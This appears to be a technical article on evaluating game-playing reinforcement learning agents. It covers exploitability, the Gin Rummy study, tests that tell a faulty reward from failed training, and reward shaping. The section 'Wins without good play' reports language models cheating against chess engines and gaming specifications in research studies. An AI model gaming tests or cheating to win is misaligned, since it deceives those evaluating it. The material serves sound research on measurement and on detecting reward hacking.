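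Calculating exact exploitability requires finding the best reply to every situation the agent can face, so it is practical only in small games, such as Kuhn poker and the slightly larger Leduc Hold'em. In simple chess endgames, a program can work backward from every checkmate to find the perfect defence. For Go or full chess, a researcher can only train an attacker against a frozen copy of the agent and see how often it wins, which gives a lower limit on exploitability. The Go attacker that beat KataGo in 95.7 percent of games shows that KataGo's exploitability at that search setting is at least 45 points. An attacker that fails proves much less, since a better one might succeed.

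### The Gin Rummy study

*A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani, 2026) shows how much a good measure can reveal. The game is Gin Rummy, in which each player holds ten cards and tries to arrange them into runs and sets. Leftover cards count as deadwood. A player can end the hand by knocking once its deadwood is worth ten points or less, or by going gin with no deadwood, which earns a bonus.

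The researchers wrote a fixed expert program. It always finds the best arrangement of its own hand, draws and discards to reduce deadwood, and knocks as early as it can. It doesn't try to guess the opponent's cards, so it is strong but not perfect. No agent trained against it.

In more than a hundred training runs, the researchers changed the algorithm, the reward, the opponents, the network and other parts of the setup. Their agents beat a random player in over 99 percent of games, but every agent lost 70 to 99 percent of its games against the expert.

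| Agent | Win rate against the expert | Win rate against the earlier champion |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, 2 million steps | 15.0% | 31.0% |
| TRPO, 2 million steps | 22.5% | 50.5% |
| Earlier self-play champion | About 30% | Not applicable |
| Best combined recipe | 34.2% ± 2.1 | 51.4% |

TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) is related to PPO but limits more strictly how far each update can move the policy. The best recipe combined TRPO with a reward that favours knocking. Training started from the earlier champion, moved gradually from random opponents to past copies and self-play, and kept the best checkpoint. The interval comes from 2,000 test games with that one checkpoint and doesn't cover variation between training runs.

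The TRPO agent was even with the champion head to head but did about seven points worse than the champion against the expert. Under the Elo model, two equally rated players have the same win rate against any third player, so this is a mild case of results that a single rating scale can't represent. A researcher who tested the agent only against the champion would have concluded that the two were equally strong.

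Rewards changed how the agents won against weak players. With a reward that favoured knocking, an agent ended 97 percent of its games against the random player by knocking and won 99.4 percent. With one that favoured gin, it went gin in 22 percent of games and won 98.3 percent. Against the expert, the gin rate stayed below 1 percent even when the reward for gin was three times the reward for knocking. Kelidari and colleagues conclude that a reward can set an agent's style but can't make it adopt a habit that loses games.

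That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The expert knocks as soon as the rules allow, so many games probably end before the agents could complete a gin hand. The agents may still have been trying for gin. The researchers also list the reward for knocking among the changes that helped, so it had some effect on strength. The expert's own results are better evidence that waiting for gin is bad play. Its win rate against the champion fell from 70 to 15 percent when it held out for gin.

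A dense reward that scored each move by its agreement with an evaluator over the next few steps harmed training. With a two-step horizon, the agent never learned, and with a five-step horizon, it stalled after about 500,000 steps. Kelidari and colleagues write that it was "farming instant points instead of winning". This resembles the invented farmer more closely than most recorded cases do, but they report that the win rate stalled, not that it fell. Not every intermediate reward was harmful, since the best recipe included a small, non-potential-based bonus for reducing deadwood.

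Kelidari and colleagues also report that agents get worse after their peak. Across nine runs, the best checkpoint beat the last by 2.5 points on average. Some or all of this gap may be luck, because the broad comparisons used 400 to 600 games per test. If a run had ten equally strong checkpoints and each played 500 games, the best would beat the last by about 3 points on average from sampling error alone. Kelidari and colleagues did test their headline agent again over 2,000 games. They also acknowledge that they used the expert to select the checkpoint, so the expert had some influence on the agent's development even though it was not part of the training.

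They couldn't explain why the agents stopped improving in the mid-thirties. Larger or different networks made no detectable difference, and showing the learner its opponent's hand didn't help either (24.7 percent against the expert with the hand shown, compared with 25.5 without). A researcher who tested the agents only against the random player might never have noticed the ceiling.

To check their method, they repeated it in Leduc Hold'em with a nearly perfect reference player, whose exploitability was 0.026 in the game's payoff units. A simple self-play learner lost only 0.085 per game to it on average, while random play lost about 0.78. The learner's near-parity doesn't prove that it was hard to exploit, since an agent that always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors also breaks even on average against a perfect player.

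For games without a ready-made expert, Kelidari and colleagues recommend the strongest available simple program, or a checkpoint or rated pool frozen before the comparison starts. The reference can be imperfect as long as it stays the same.

### Wins without good play

An accurate count of wins can still mislead if the agent wins by some means other than playing well. The clearest measurements of this come from language models. They receive the task in words, so their behaviour isn't evidence about what self-play training produces, but the problem for the win rate is the same.

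In early 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, told seven models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine much stronger than any human. TIME reported that OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 percent of trials and succeeded in 6 percent. DeepSeek R1 tried in 11 percent and never succeeded. The other five, including the later o1 and o3-mini, didn't try without hints from the researchers. The researchers called the numbers approximate because developers change their models without notice. They also thought an unstable connection had probably lowered R1's rate. Palisade later reported a larger effect with another OpenAI model, o3.

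A table that listed only results would show o1-preview winning several games in a hundred against one of the best chess players in the world. That should arouse suspicion, because *LLM CHESS* (2025) found that many language models can't consistently beat a player who moves at random.

In a 2026 follow-up, Gerson and Aditya tested GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro on chess and a larger version of tic-tac-toe. When a model could only cheat or lose at tic-tac-toe, it cheated either almost never or almost always. When it could buy a legitimate hint, it cheated more often as the hint became more expensive. One can therefore learn little about a model from a single cheating rate without knowing what else the model could have done. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) also found specification gaming outside games, in every model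 tested across eight other kinds of task. In four pairs of models, reasoning training raised the rate of specification gaming by 32 to 170 percent.

A win rate can fall sharply with no change in the model. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played a strong chess engine in a test of its "ability". It used help that the test's designer had not intended in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one. After Hoang changed the wording to ask for its "own reasoning", it used such help in one game out of ten, winning one and losing nine. Its win rate fell from 95 to 10 percent. Ten games is a small sample, but chance can't plausibly explain a drop that large.

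Hoang argues that the original wording was ambiguous, since a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. On this view, the model failed to guess an unstated rule rather than broke one it understood. A reader, Brendan Long, objected that people need to know in advance whether a system will do what they mean, and can't try every phrasing to find one that works. Both points seem right, but they concern blame and safety, and the 95 percent was wrong as a measure of chess skill under either reading.

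In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) separated wins that involved cheating from wins that didn't. They planted opportunities to cheat in 21 text-based games and had the program automatically record when a model took one. Across 12 models, an average of 17.2 percent of three-game sessions included cheating, and the models won 52.1 percent of the games in which they didn't cheat. Reading a planted solution reliably raised the win rate, but the effect of exploiting planted bugs varied from game to game.

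Even the win rate in honest games can overstate a model's skill. Roth and colleagues found that models usually cheated more on harder tasks, so excluding the games in which a model cheated leaves an easier set. Suppose half of a model's games are easy and half are hard, and that if it played honestly it would win 80 percent of the easy ones and 20 percent of the hard ones, or 50 percent overall. If it cheats in half of the hard games, its win rate over the remaining games is (40 + 5)/75 = 60 percent. It would be fairer to remove the opportunity to cheat and have the model play every game again.

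## Tests that separate a wrong reward from failed training

Five tests can narrow down why an agent's return rises while its win rate falls. The first three need only saved checkpoints and some extra games, and the last two need new training runs.

A hypothetical training run with made-up numbers shows how the tests work. An agent again plays the game in which captured pieces return to the board, training by self-play for 40,000 games. It receives a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0.1 per capture, with no discounting. If a game reaches 250 steps, the player with more pieces wins. Between the checkpoints at game 20,000 (the early agent) and game 40,000 (the late agent), the logged return climbs from 1.5 to 3.4, while the win rate against a fixed reference opponent drops from 70 to 35 percent.

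### Test 1: recompute both curves from the same games

The engineer plays both checkpoints against the same frozen opponents and computes the return and the win rate from the same games. The seats, scoring and rule for picking moves must stay the same. If training discounts rewards, the engineer must apply the same discount when computing the return.

In the invented run, each checkpoint plays 1,000 games against the reference opponent:

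early agent: 6 captures, 70 percent wins, return 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0

late agent: 30 captures, 35 percent wins, return 3.0 − 0.3 = 2.7

The divergence is real, and it is already evidence against the reward, because the better of the two players earns less. If the return had stopped rising once the opponents were fixed, the logged rise would have come from a change in opponents or scale. A win rate that still fell would then suggest failed training. If the win rate had held steady in the new games, the original drop would probably have been sampling error.

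*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) sorts changes between checkpoints in much the same way for small language models trained on a learned reward. If the reward rises while an outside judge's score falls, the paper calls it reward hacking, and if both fall, optimisation collapse. In 3 of 12 training setups, reward hacking appeared in comparisons of single prompts but not in the averages over all prompts. A game agent's average can hide the same problem if the agent farms reward against one opponent and plays properly against the rest, so listing the results for each opponent separately is useful.

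If the results are split too finely, however, the differences are mostly noise. In Abahana's most aggressive setup, both scores changed in 120 of 256 comparisons. Of these, 37 counted as reward hacking and 30 went the opposite way, while both scores rose in 26 and fell in 27. If each score had moved up or down at random, each group would have had about 30.

### Test 2: log each part of the reward and the length of the games

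The total return doesn't show where the extra reward comes from. The engineer therefore logs the reward from captures, results and any other source as separate curves, along with the number of steps per game. If the reward from intermediate events grows while the reward from results shrinks, a wrong reward function is the most likely cause. If all the growth is in a potential-based term that should cancel out, the log probably omits the discount.

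In the invented run, the reward from captures rises from 0.6 to 3.0 and the reward from game results falls from 0.4 to −0.3. The average game lengthens from 90 to 210 steps. Longer games explain only part of the rise in capture reward, because captures per 100 steps also go up, from about 7 to 14.

This test can err because a weak player may also capture many pieces. An agent that has lost the ability to finish a game will play on and can keep capturing pieces as they return. The component curves look the same whether the agent can't win or puts off winning.

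Positions in which the agent can win immediately help to distinguish a wrong reward from failed training. Suppose the late agent takes the win in 92 percent of such positions when there is nothing to capture, but in only 20 percent when there is. It can evidently still find wins, because an agent that had lost the skill would miss them in both kinds of position. The two sets of positions should be about equally difficult, since a win may be harder to spot on a crowded board.

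### Test 3: score a strong player under the training reward

The engineer next has a strong player play the same opponents and totals the training reward it would have received. If the strong player's total is lower than the agent's, as with the finisher's 1.0 and the farmer's 3.2, the reward is wrong. If it is higher, training has failed to find play that earns more reward.

Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, calls this the Optimization Verification test and applies it to any program that searches for a high-scoring output. One of his examples is a helicopter that learns to land with its engine off but lands more roughly than a human pilot. The engineer computes the reward for both landings. If the pilot's reward is higher, the learning algorithm needs work; otherwise, the reward function does. Ng points out that the pilot only has to land better than the program, not perfectly.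 In a game with random moves or varying opponents, the engineer has to average the rewards over many games because a single comparison is unreliable.

In the invented run, a scripted expert wins 90 percent of its games against the reference opponent and makes 8 captures per game. It earns a reward of 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, well below the late agent's 2.7, even though it is a much better player.

Neither outcome is conclusive. When the expert earns less, the reward ranks these two players wrongly, but a third player might win often and earn more than either. The reward would then favour strong play, and the agent's training would have stalled before reaching it. The engineer can look for such a player by changing the expert so that it takes every free piece before finishing the game. Suppose this version makes 20 captures and wins 70 percent of its games. It earns 2.0 + 0.4 = 2.4, still less than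 the late agent, so farming does seem to reduce wins in this game.

When the expert earns more reward than the agent, the agent isn't collecting as much as it could. The reward could still be wrong, because a weak player that nobody has tried might earn more than the expert.

### Test 4: train longer against frozen opponents

Training the agent against frozen opponents rules out co-adaptation and cycling, because these opponents can't adapt to it. If the return keeps rising while the win rate against them keeps falling, the algorithm is successfully optimizing the reward, but the reward is wrong. If the win rate recovers as the return rises, the changing opponents in self-play were probably the problem. If the return falls or swings up and down, learning is unstable.

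The best starting point is the early agent, which still plays well. In the invented run, this agent trains for another 20,000 games against four frozen checkpoints.

| Extra training games | Captures per game | Win rate against the frozen four | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 55% | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 45% | 1.9 |
| 20,000 | 32 | 30% | 2.8 |

The agent wins less often against its training opponents, so a failure to generalise can't explain the decline. A failure to optimise can't explain it either, because the return triples.

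The choice of frozen opponents can invalidate this test. The pool should include a copy of the late agent, because the agent may be able to farm reward only against an opponent that also farms it. Any claim about general strength requires tests against opponents from outside the pool.

A faulty reward can also go undetected if the training run is too short, because it often improves play at first. Two studies from 2022 show what the later decline can look like.

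### Controlled experiments with faulty rewards

Pan and colleagues trained agents on nine deliberately faulty rewards. Some gave the right aims the wrong weights, some replaced one measure with another, and some measured only part of what mattered.

| Environment | Faulty rewards | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated road traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Restrictions during a COVID epidemic | 2 | 1 | 1 |
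| Riverraid, an Atari game | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin doses for a diabetic patient | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a highway. The true aim was to keep commutes short, but the reward measured average speed. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with networks above a certain size learned to stop their cars on the ramp. This let the many cars on the highway move faster, which raised the average speed even though the cars on the ramp stayed stopped.

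Most of these experiments varied the size of the network. The one closest to the fourth test varied the length of training in Riverraid, with a reward that penalised jerky flying too little. The true reward rose along with the faulty one at first and then fell. Pan and colleagues still list this reward as harmless, apparently because larger networks didn't make it worse. An engineer who tests a reward only by enlarging the network can therefore miss a fault that appears with longer training.

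They also found that the faulty and true rewards usually had a strong positive correlation across games, even in agents that were exploiting the difference. So the reward may still be faulty even if an agent wins more often in its high-return games.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the decline for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and scored the results with the large one.

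They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which shows how far the trained policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy. With d for its square root, the true score under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and is back at its starting level where log d = α/β. So d has to grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, between the peak and the loss of the whole gain.

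Gao and colleagues also report that the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d is roughly proportional to training time. On that assumption, a run that lasts 20 percent longer than it took to reach the peak loses about 2 percent of the gain, which an engineer would probably not notice. A run that lasts twice as long loses 39 percent.

For best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, the formula was R(d) = d(α − βd). The researchers chose it using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. So this decline was smooth and predictable, whereas four of the declines in the experiments by Pan and colleagues were abrupt.

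The studies also differ on whether more capable agents do more damage. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Two sizes are too few to settle this, and learned rewards may fail differently from handwritten ones. Neither study used self-play, so they support only a general expectation that a game agent's performance will rise and then fall, and how quickly this happens is hard to predict.

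Later work mostly confirms the curve for language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits models trained without a separate reward model, when success is measured by how often GPT-4 prefers their answers in comparisons. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d fit about as well, so the data don't show that the logarithmic form is the right one.

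Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, explain the early part of the curve and add the effect of data. They treat the task as picking the best of many random candidates with the help of M comparisons. With a KL budget of K, they prove that the gain in true score can't exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true scores and p is the share of candidates that suit a given prompt. Up to a point, the possible gain grows with the square root of K. Past that point the comparisons have no more information to give, and further optimisation risks exploiting errors in the learned reward.

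Because of the logarithm, extra comparisons raise the ceiling set by the data slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 37 percent. In experiments over that range, the best score that Aouad and colleagues could reach followed the predicted shape closely (R² between 0.95 and 0.99), although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. They only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and left tests with policy training to future work. More comparison data will not correct a handwritten capture reward.

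### Test 5: change the reward and the opponents, separately and together

The last test continues training from the collapsed checkpoint in four ways, each for 10,000 more games. In the invented run, the repaired reward makes the capture bonuses potential-based, and the new opponent mix uses frozen agents from other runs as opponents in a fifth of the training games. The percentages are win rates against the reference opponent at the end of this training, averaged over ten runs per cell.

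| | Same opponents | New opponent mix |
|---|---|---|
| Same reward | 33%. A recovery here would mean that the agent only needed more training. | 41%. A recovery here but not with the repaired reward alone would point to the training. |
| Repaired reward | 58%. A recovery here but not with the new opponents alone would point to the reward. | 74%. A recovery only here would mean that either fault was enough to keep the agent weak. |

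If either change alone brings a full recovery, the table can't show which fault came first. If no cell recovers, the cause may lie elsewhere in the training, such as badly scaled inputs, or the checkpoint may be too damaged to learn from. Repeating the test from the early agent can show which of these is true.

The number of runs each cell needs depends on how much the runs vary. Singh's ten runs of version 3 had a standard deviation of 12.6 points. At that level of variation, with ten runs per cell, the difference between two cells has a margin of error of about ±11 points. Repairing the reward alone adds 25 points, which is clearly outside that margin. Changing the opponents alone adds 8, which could be chance, but changing them once the reward is repaired adds 16. The reward was therefore the larger fault, but the opponents also mattered.

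With one run per cell, the margin would be ±35 points and even the effect of the reward would be uncertain. Wu (2024), in an MIT lecture on evaluation, lists the random seed, inherited code, network design and discount rate among the things that can change a reinforcement learning result, so these should be the same in every cell. The unchanged cell needs as many runs as the others. *My Reinforcement Learning Learnings*, an account of building an agent for the game CodeCraft, recommends keeping old versions of the code runnable, because an apparent decline may only mean the earlier run was lucky.

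Even with enough runs, the effects of the two changes can't be fully separated. In self-play, a new reward also changes the opponents. A new opponent mix can also stop an agent from exploiting a faulty reward if it contains so many finishers that farming is no longer worthwhile. Singh's version 3 corresponds only to the top right cell, so the cause of its success is uncertain for the same reason.

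Changing the reward also makes the network's predictions of future returns inaccurate, because they were trained on the old reward. The agent may play worse until these predictions adjust. The engineer can retrain them before letting the policy change, or at least run all four cells long enough for this effect to pass.

### Automated detection

These tests take time, and several researchers have tried to automate the search for faulty rewards. Pan and colleagues tested three detectors that flag bad policies by measuring how much their choices differ from those of one trusted policy in the same situations. They scored each detector by how often it would rate a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random good one, so guessing would score 50 percent. Scores ranged from 45 to 89 percent, and each detector fell below 60 percent on at least one of the five tasks.

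A detector like this would be little use for telling a wrong reward from failed training, because an agent that farms the reward, one that has forgotten how to play, and one that has become much stronger all differ from the trusted policy.

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) tested six detectors on 15 environments and five learning algorithms. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, the combined system found 81.7 percent of the reward hacking, and 78.4 percent of its alarms were correct. The other 13,091 episodes can't count as a test because their labels came from agreement among the detectors themselves.

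Some of these detectors compare the reward with a separate measure of the true objective. One flags a sharp drop in their correlation within a window of 50 steps. A board game gives its result only at the end, so there would be nothing to correlate within a game. The detector could compare whole games instead, but it would then be looking for much the same divergence that the engineer's two curves show, and it couldn't identify the cause.

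Abahana tried to predict reward hacking from the scores, the model's uncertainty and the properties of its answers at the previous checkpoint. The best predictor caught 79 percent of cases, but only one in six of its alarms was correct. The training and test data shared prompts and training runs, so the method might do worse on a new run.

Another approach tests the evaluator without the agent. *RubricRobustness*, a tool presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, takes answers that an automatic grader has already scored and damages them by reversing statements, removing parts or adding irrelevant text. It then checks whether the grader detects the damage.

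The same idea works for a game reward. The engineer deliberately makes a strong player worse and checks that its return falls. Suppose the scripted expert plays a random move one time in ten. Its games get longer, its captures rise from 8 to 14, and its win rate drops from 90 to 65 percent. Its return rises from 1.6 to 1.4 + 0.3 = 1.7 because it got worse. Failed training can't be the reason, since nothing was learning. A reward that passes this test may still fail with a different handicap, so one handicap isn't enough.

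### Hard cases

When both faults are present, repairing the training first can lower the win rate further, because a better learner farms captures more efficiently. The engineer may then throw away a useful repair. The safer order is to check the measurements, then repair the reward, and only then judge changes to the training. The invented run may have both faults. A simple script that only recaptures makes 45 captures and wins 5 percent of its games, for a return of 4.5 − 0.9 = 3.6. The late agent's return is only 2.7, so it isn't very good at maximising even the faulty reward.

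Many games have no expert program to serve as the strong player, but the best earlier checkpoint will often do, because the comparison only needs a player that wins more than the current agent. The engineer can also use recorded human games, if the opponents were similar, or let the agent itself look several moves ahead and choose the line most likely to win. On a smaller board, the engineer may be able to compute perfect play, but a reward that is safe there may not be safe on the full board, where games are longer and have more captures.

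A strong player's return can also depend heavily on its opponent. Suppose the expert and the late agent each play a random player and a cautious defender:

| Opponent | Expert: captures, wins, return | Late agent: captures, wins, return |
|---|---|---|
| Random player | 2, 99%, 1.18 | 45, 60%, 4.7 |
| Cautious defender | 25, 80%, 3.1 | 22, 25%, 1.7 |

The reward looks wrong when the expert plays the random player, because the expert wins so quickly that it captures almost nothing, but training looks wrong when the expert plays the defender, because it earns more than the agent does. Averaging the two results would hide this disagreement. The opponent the agent met in training matters most for explaining the run, and in self-play that opponent is a copy of the agent. The late agent earns 3.4 per game against its copy. If the expert takes over one seat and earns 2.0, with 12 captures and a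 90 percent win rate, the agent has no incentive to switch to the expert's style. If the expert earned 4.0 instead, better play would earn more reward, and training would have failed to find it.

A wrong reward is hardest to detect while the agent is too weak to exploit it. At game 5,000, the invented agent makes 3 captures and wins 30 percent of its games, for a return of −0.1. The expert earns 1.6, so the reward passes the third test, and it keeps passing until the agent learns to farm. The reward in the traffic experiment would also have passed with the small networks. An agent can start exploiting a fault suddenly, so a long record of passes is weak evidence that the reward is right.

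The engineer can look for an exploit before the agent finds it, either by writing a farming script, as above, or by training a separate agent on captures alone and scoring it under the full reward. If either scores higher than the expert, the reward is unsafe even if the current agent behaves well. A failed search is only weak evidence that the reward is safe, because a better farming strategy might exist.

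A simple calculation can sometimes guarantee that the policy with the highest return also wins nearly as often as possible against a fixed opponent. Let w be the bonus per capture and N the largest number of captures possible in a game. Captures can add at most wN to the return, while raising the win rate from 0 to 100 percent adds 2. The policy with the highest return can therefore fall short of the best possible win rate by at most wN/2. If a 250-step game has room for 50 captures, a bonus of 0.1 gives a limit of 2.5, or 250 percentage points, which guarantees nothing because win rates can't differ by more than 100 points. A bonus of 0.002 limits the shortfall to 5 points.

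## Whether to reward only the win

An agent that earns 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing else gains no reward from captures that don't help it win. Against a fixed opponent, its undiscounted return therefore can't rise while its win rate falls, which is the argument for dropping every intermediate reward. However, a single reward at the end of a long game may give the agent too little information to learn from, and self-play with so little information can settle on a poor style. Dropping the intermediate rewards would then fix the specification error but make optimisation fail.

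### AlphaZero and the case for the win alone

AlphaZero is the standard example of success with a win-only reward. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* explains that it learned chess, shogi and Go from a result of −1, 0 or 1 at the end of each game. Its designers gave it the rules but no piece values or other advice about good play. They did not have to weigh the reward for capturing pieces against the reward for winning, so training could not exploit a badly chosen weight. In 100 games of chess against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

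But AlphaZero learned from more than the result of each game. Before each move it searched through possible continuations, and its network learned to predict the move that the search rated best as well as the final result. Every position therefore gave the network a move to learn from, even in a lost game. AlphaZero also had 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating games. An agent trained with PPO and no search, like Singh's, has neither the search's moves to learn from nor that much computing power. AlphaZero is strong evidence that a win-only reward can be enough, but much weaker evidence that it will be enough for a small project with a simpler algorithm.

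### OpenAI Five and the case for shaping

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy a building in each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 steps for the agent, compared with about 80 moves in chess. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) trained OpenAI Five to play it with PPO and no search. They wanted to maximise the chance of winning but used a shaped reward, and they report that its extra signals were important for training.

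Because of discounting, an agent can learn little from a distant win. During training, OpenAI raised the discount factor from 0.998, which halves a reward's value every 46 seconds, to 0.9997, which halves it every five minutes. Even at the higher setting, the value of a win 45 minutes away is halved nine times, to 0.2 percent of the original.

The main parts of the reward were:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
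|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | The hero |
| Losing the courier, which carries items | −2 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per unit | The hero |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | The hero |
| Gaining or losing health | 2 × the change, as a fraction of full health | The hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero |

The penalty for a kill only partly offsets the reward for the large amount of gold and experience that the kill brings. One further rule mixed each hero's reward with its teammates' average so that heroes learned to cooperate, and another shrank rewards as the game went on because heroes collect far more late in a game than early.

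Berner and colleagues then made the reward zero-sum by subtracting the five enemies' average reward from each hero's own. If every hero in the game gains 500 gold, each earns 3 − 3 = 0. If one team's heroes gain 500 each and the other's gain 300, the first team's heroes earn 1.2 each and the second team's earn −1.2. This stops two teams from both profiting by collecting gold in peace, as the two farmers did in the capture game. Preventing every enemy from gaining 100 gold also gives a hero as much reward as gaining 100 itself, so the agent learns to defend without a separate reward for it.

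The subtraction doesn't guarantee that winning comes first. Each hero gets 10 points more for winning than for losing, and an average lead of about 1,670 gold is worth the same amount if we ignore the shrinking over time. The reward also wasn't potential-based, because a hero kept its reward for gold after spending or losing the gold. Berner and colleagues state that the best policy is therefore not guaranteed to stay the same.

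The agent still beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019 and then won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against the public, although 3,140 of those wins came from opponents who abandoned the game. A likely reason is that gold makes a team stronger in Dota 2, so a team that is good at building a lead is usually good at winning. *jsevillamol's Shortform*, a set of forum comments, cites OpenAI Five as a system that played well despite a "seriously buggy" reward, but calls the example "hardly conclusive". Singh's agent, which got no reward for winning but won 87.1 percent of its games against random play, is another example of a shaped reward that did little harm. In both games, unlike in the capture game, the rewarded events lead fairly directly to victory.

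### Two agents for the same game

AlphaZero and OpenAI Five differ in so many ways that comparing them can't settle the dispute. Two projects on Generals.io, an online strategy game, make a better comparison because they share a game and two authors. Each player starts with one base, called a general, and expands across a grid to raise an army. Most of the map is hidden, and a player wins by capturing the opposing general.

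Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, trained a network on 16,320 games to imitate strong human players, then improved it by self-play. With a win-only reward, the agent became too aggressive. It spent most of its time gathering an army and attacking, and experienced players learned to hold off the attack and win later. Straka and Schmid then added potential-based shaping, using a score that rises as the agent's land, army and castles grow relative to the opponent's. The shaped agent beat the win-only agent in 71.9 percent of 2,000 games.

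Correct potential-based shaping doesn't change the best policy, so the win-only reward can't have favoured the aggressive style over better play. The training got stuck, which makes this the clearest published case of the failure that defenders of shaping warn about.

The shaped agent's 71.9 percent win rate against the win-only agent probably overstates how much stronger it was in general. Against the network trained only to imitate humans, the win-only agent won 68.8 percent of its games and the shaped agent won 73.6 percent. Under the Elo model, those results imply that the shaped agent would win only about 56 percent of its games against the win-only agent. Much of its advantage seems to have come from playing an opponent that attacks too much.

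A year later, *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* reported the opposite outcome with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The new agent ranked first on the game's public ladder for ten consecutive weeks and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It also won 22 of 23 games against the final 2025 agent, which was trained with reward shaping, and lost the other to a connection failure.

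| | 2025 project | 2026 project |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Imitation of human games | Random weights |
| Hardware for the final agent | One H100 processor for 36 hours | Four H200 processors for seven days |
| Experience | 143 million samples | 260 billion steps |
| Part of the network that self-play changed | The output layers | All of it |
| Result with a win-only reward | Overly aggressive play | First on the public ladder |

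*Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (Straka, 2026) describes both projects and gives the figures for experience. The 2026 agent had about 19 times as many processor-hours but about 1,800 times as much experience, mainly because the researchers had rewritten the game's simulator to run on the graphics processor. Straka describes the aggressive style as a local optimum, meaning that any small change to it made the results worse even though a very different style would have been better. On this account, an agent can escape the local optimum with enough experience, and shaping helps it escape with less.

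That explanation is plausible, but the agent's starting point also changed. An agent that begins by imitating people can already attack, and perfecting that attack may be easier than discovering patient play. In 2025, self-play also left the main body of the network unchanged from the imitation stage, which may have limited the styles the agent could learn.

The 2026 agent was rewarded only for winning, but it also had help in training. On a full-sized map, a beginner that moves at random almost never captures the enemy general, so almost every game would have given the agent nothing to learn from. The researchers started with the two generals only 2 to 6 cells apart and widened the gap in five stages, moving on whenever the agent won at least 60 percent of its test games against a random player. Like AlphaZero's search, this gave the agent something to learn from more often while still rewarding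 only the win.

The researchers also did not discount the result. Straka explains that discounting penalises a later loss less, so a losing agent stalls instead of attempting a comeback. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent can either lose for certain in 100 steps or take a gamble that decides the game in 10. Stalling is worth −0.99^100, or about −0.37. A gamble with probability p of winning is worth about 0.90 × (2p − 1), which is better than stalling only if p is above about 30 percent. The agent would choose a certain loss over a 25 percent chance of winning. So even a win-only reward can contain a specification error if the training discounts it heavily.

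### How much shaping helped in 2026

The 2026 paper directly compares the win-only reward with potential-based shaping on a smaller map. The researchers trained four agents with each, using the same four random seeds for both and one processor per agent. All eight agents started from random weights.

The shaped agents were slightly behind at first, but after 24 hours they led by about 150 Elo points and won 75 percent of direct games. After 48 hours they led by about 90 points and won 65 percent. The researchers suggest that the lead would keep shrinking, since the final agent trained on roughly ten times as much experience.

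After 48 hours, the shaped agent's leads for the four seeds were 2, −1, 152 and 219 points. With only four pairs that vary so much, the average lead of 93 has a margin of error of about ±175, so it isn't clear that shaping still helped by then. Two points in time are also too few to show that the lead would eventually fall to zero.

Straka's account of the project mentions an earlier comparison with the opposite result, in which the shaped agent learned more slowly and then became unstable. The four-seed experiment deserves more weight because it came later and the paper gives its settings and the result for every seed. Still, the conflicting results suggest that the effect of shaping can depend on details of the setup.

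A decisive experiment would vary the reward, the starting point and the length of training separately. Half the agents would start from human imitation and half from random weights. Within each half, some would receive the win-only reward and others the shaped one, and all would train for as long as the 2026 agent did. The researchers would test checkpoints from throughout training against the same frozen opponents, including the 2025 agent and the strongest hand-written program.

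If the win-only agents caught up from both starting points, lack of experience would explain the 2025 failure. If only those with random starts caught up, human imitation would be the more likely cause. If the shaped agents stayed ahead from both starting points, the 2026 agent could have been stronger still with shaping. The obstacle is computing time, since one full run takes 672 processor-hours. If results varied between seeds as much as they did in the small experiment, measuring the lead to within about 85 points would take nine pairs of runs from each starting point, or about 24,000 processor-hours in total. The small experiment took 382.

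### Rewards for caution in a war game

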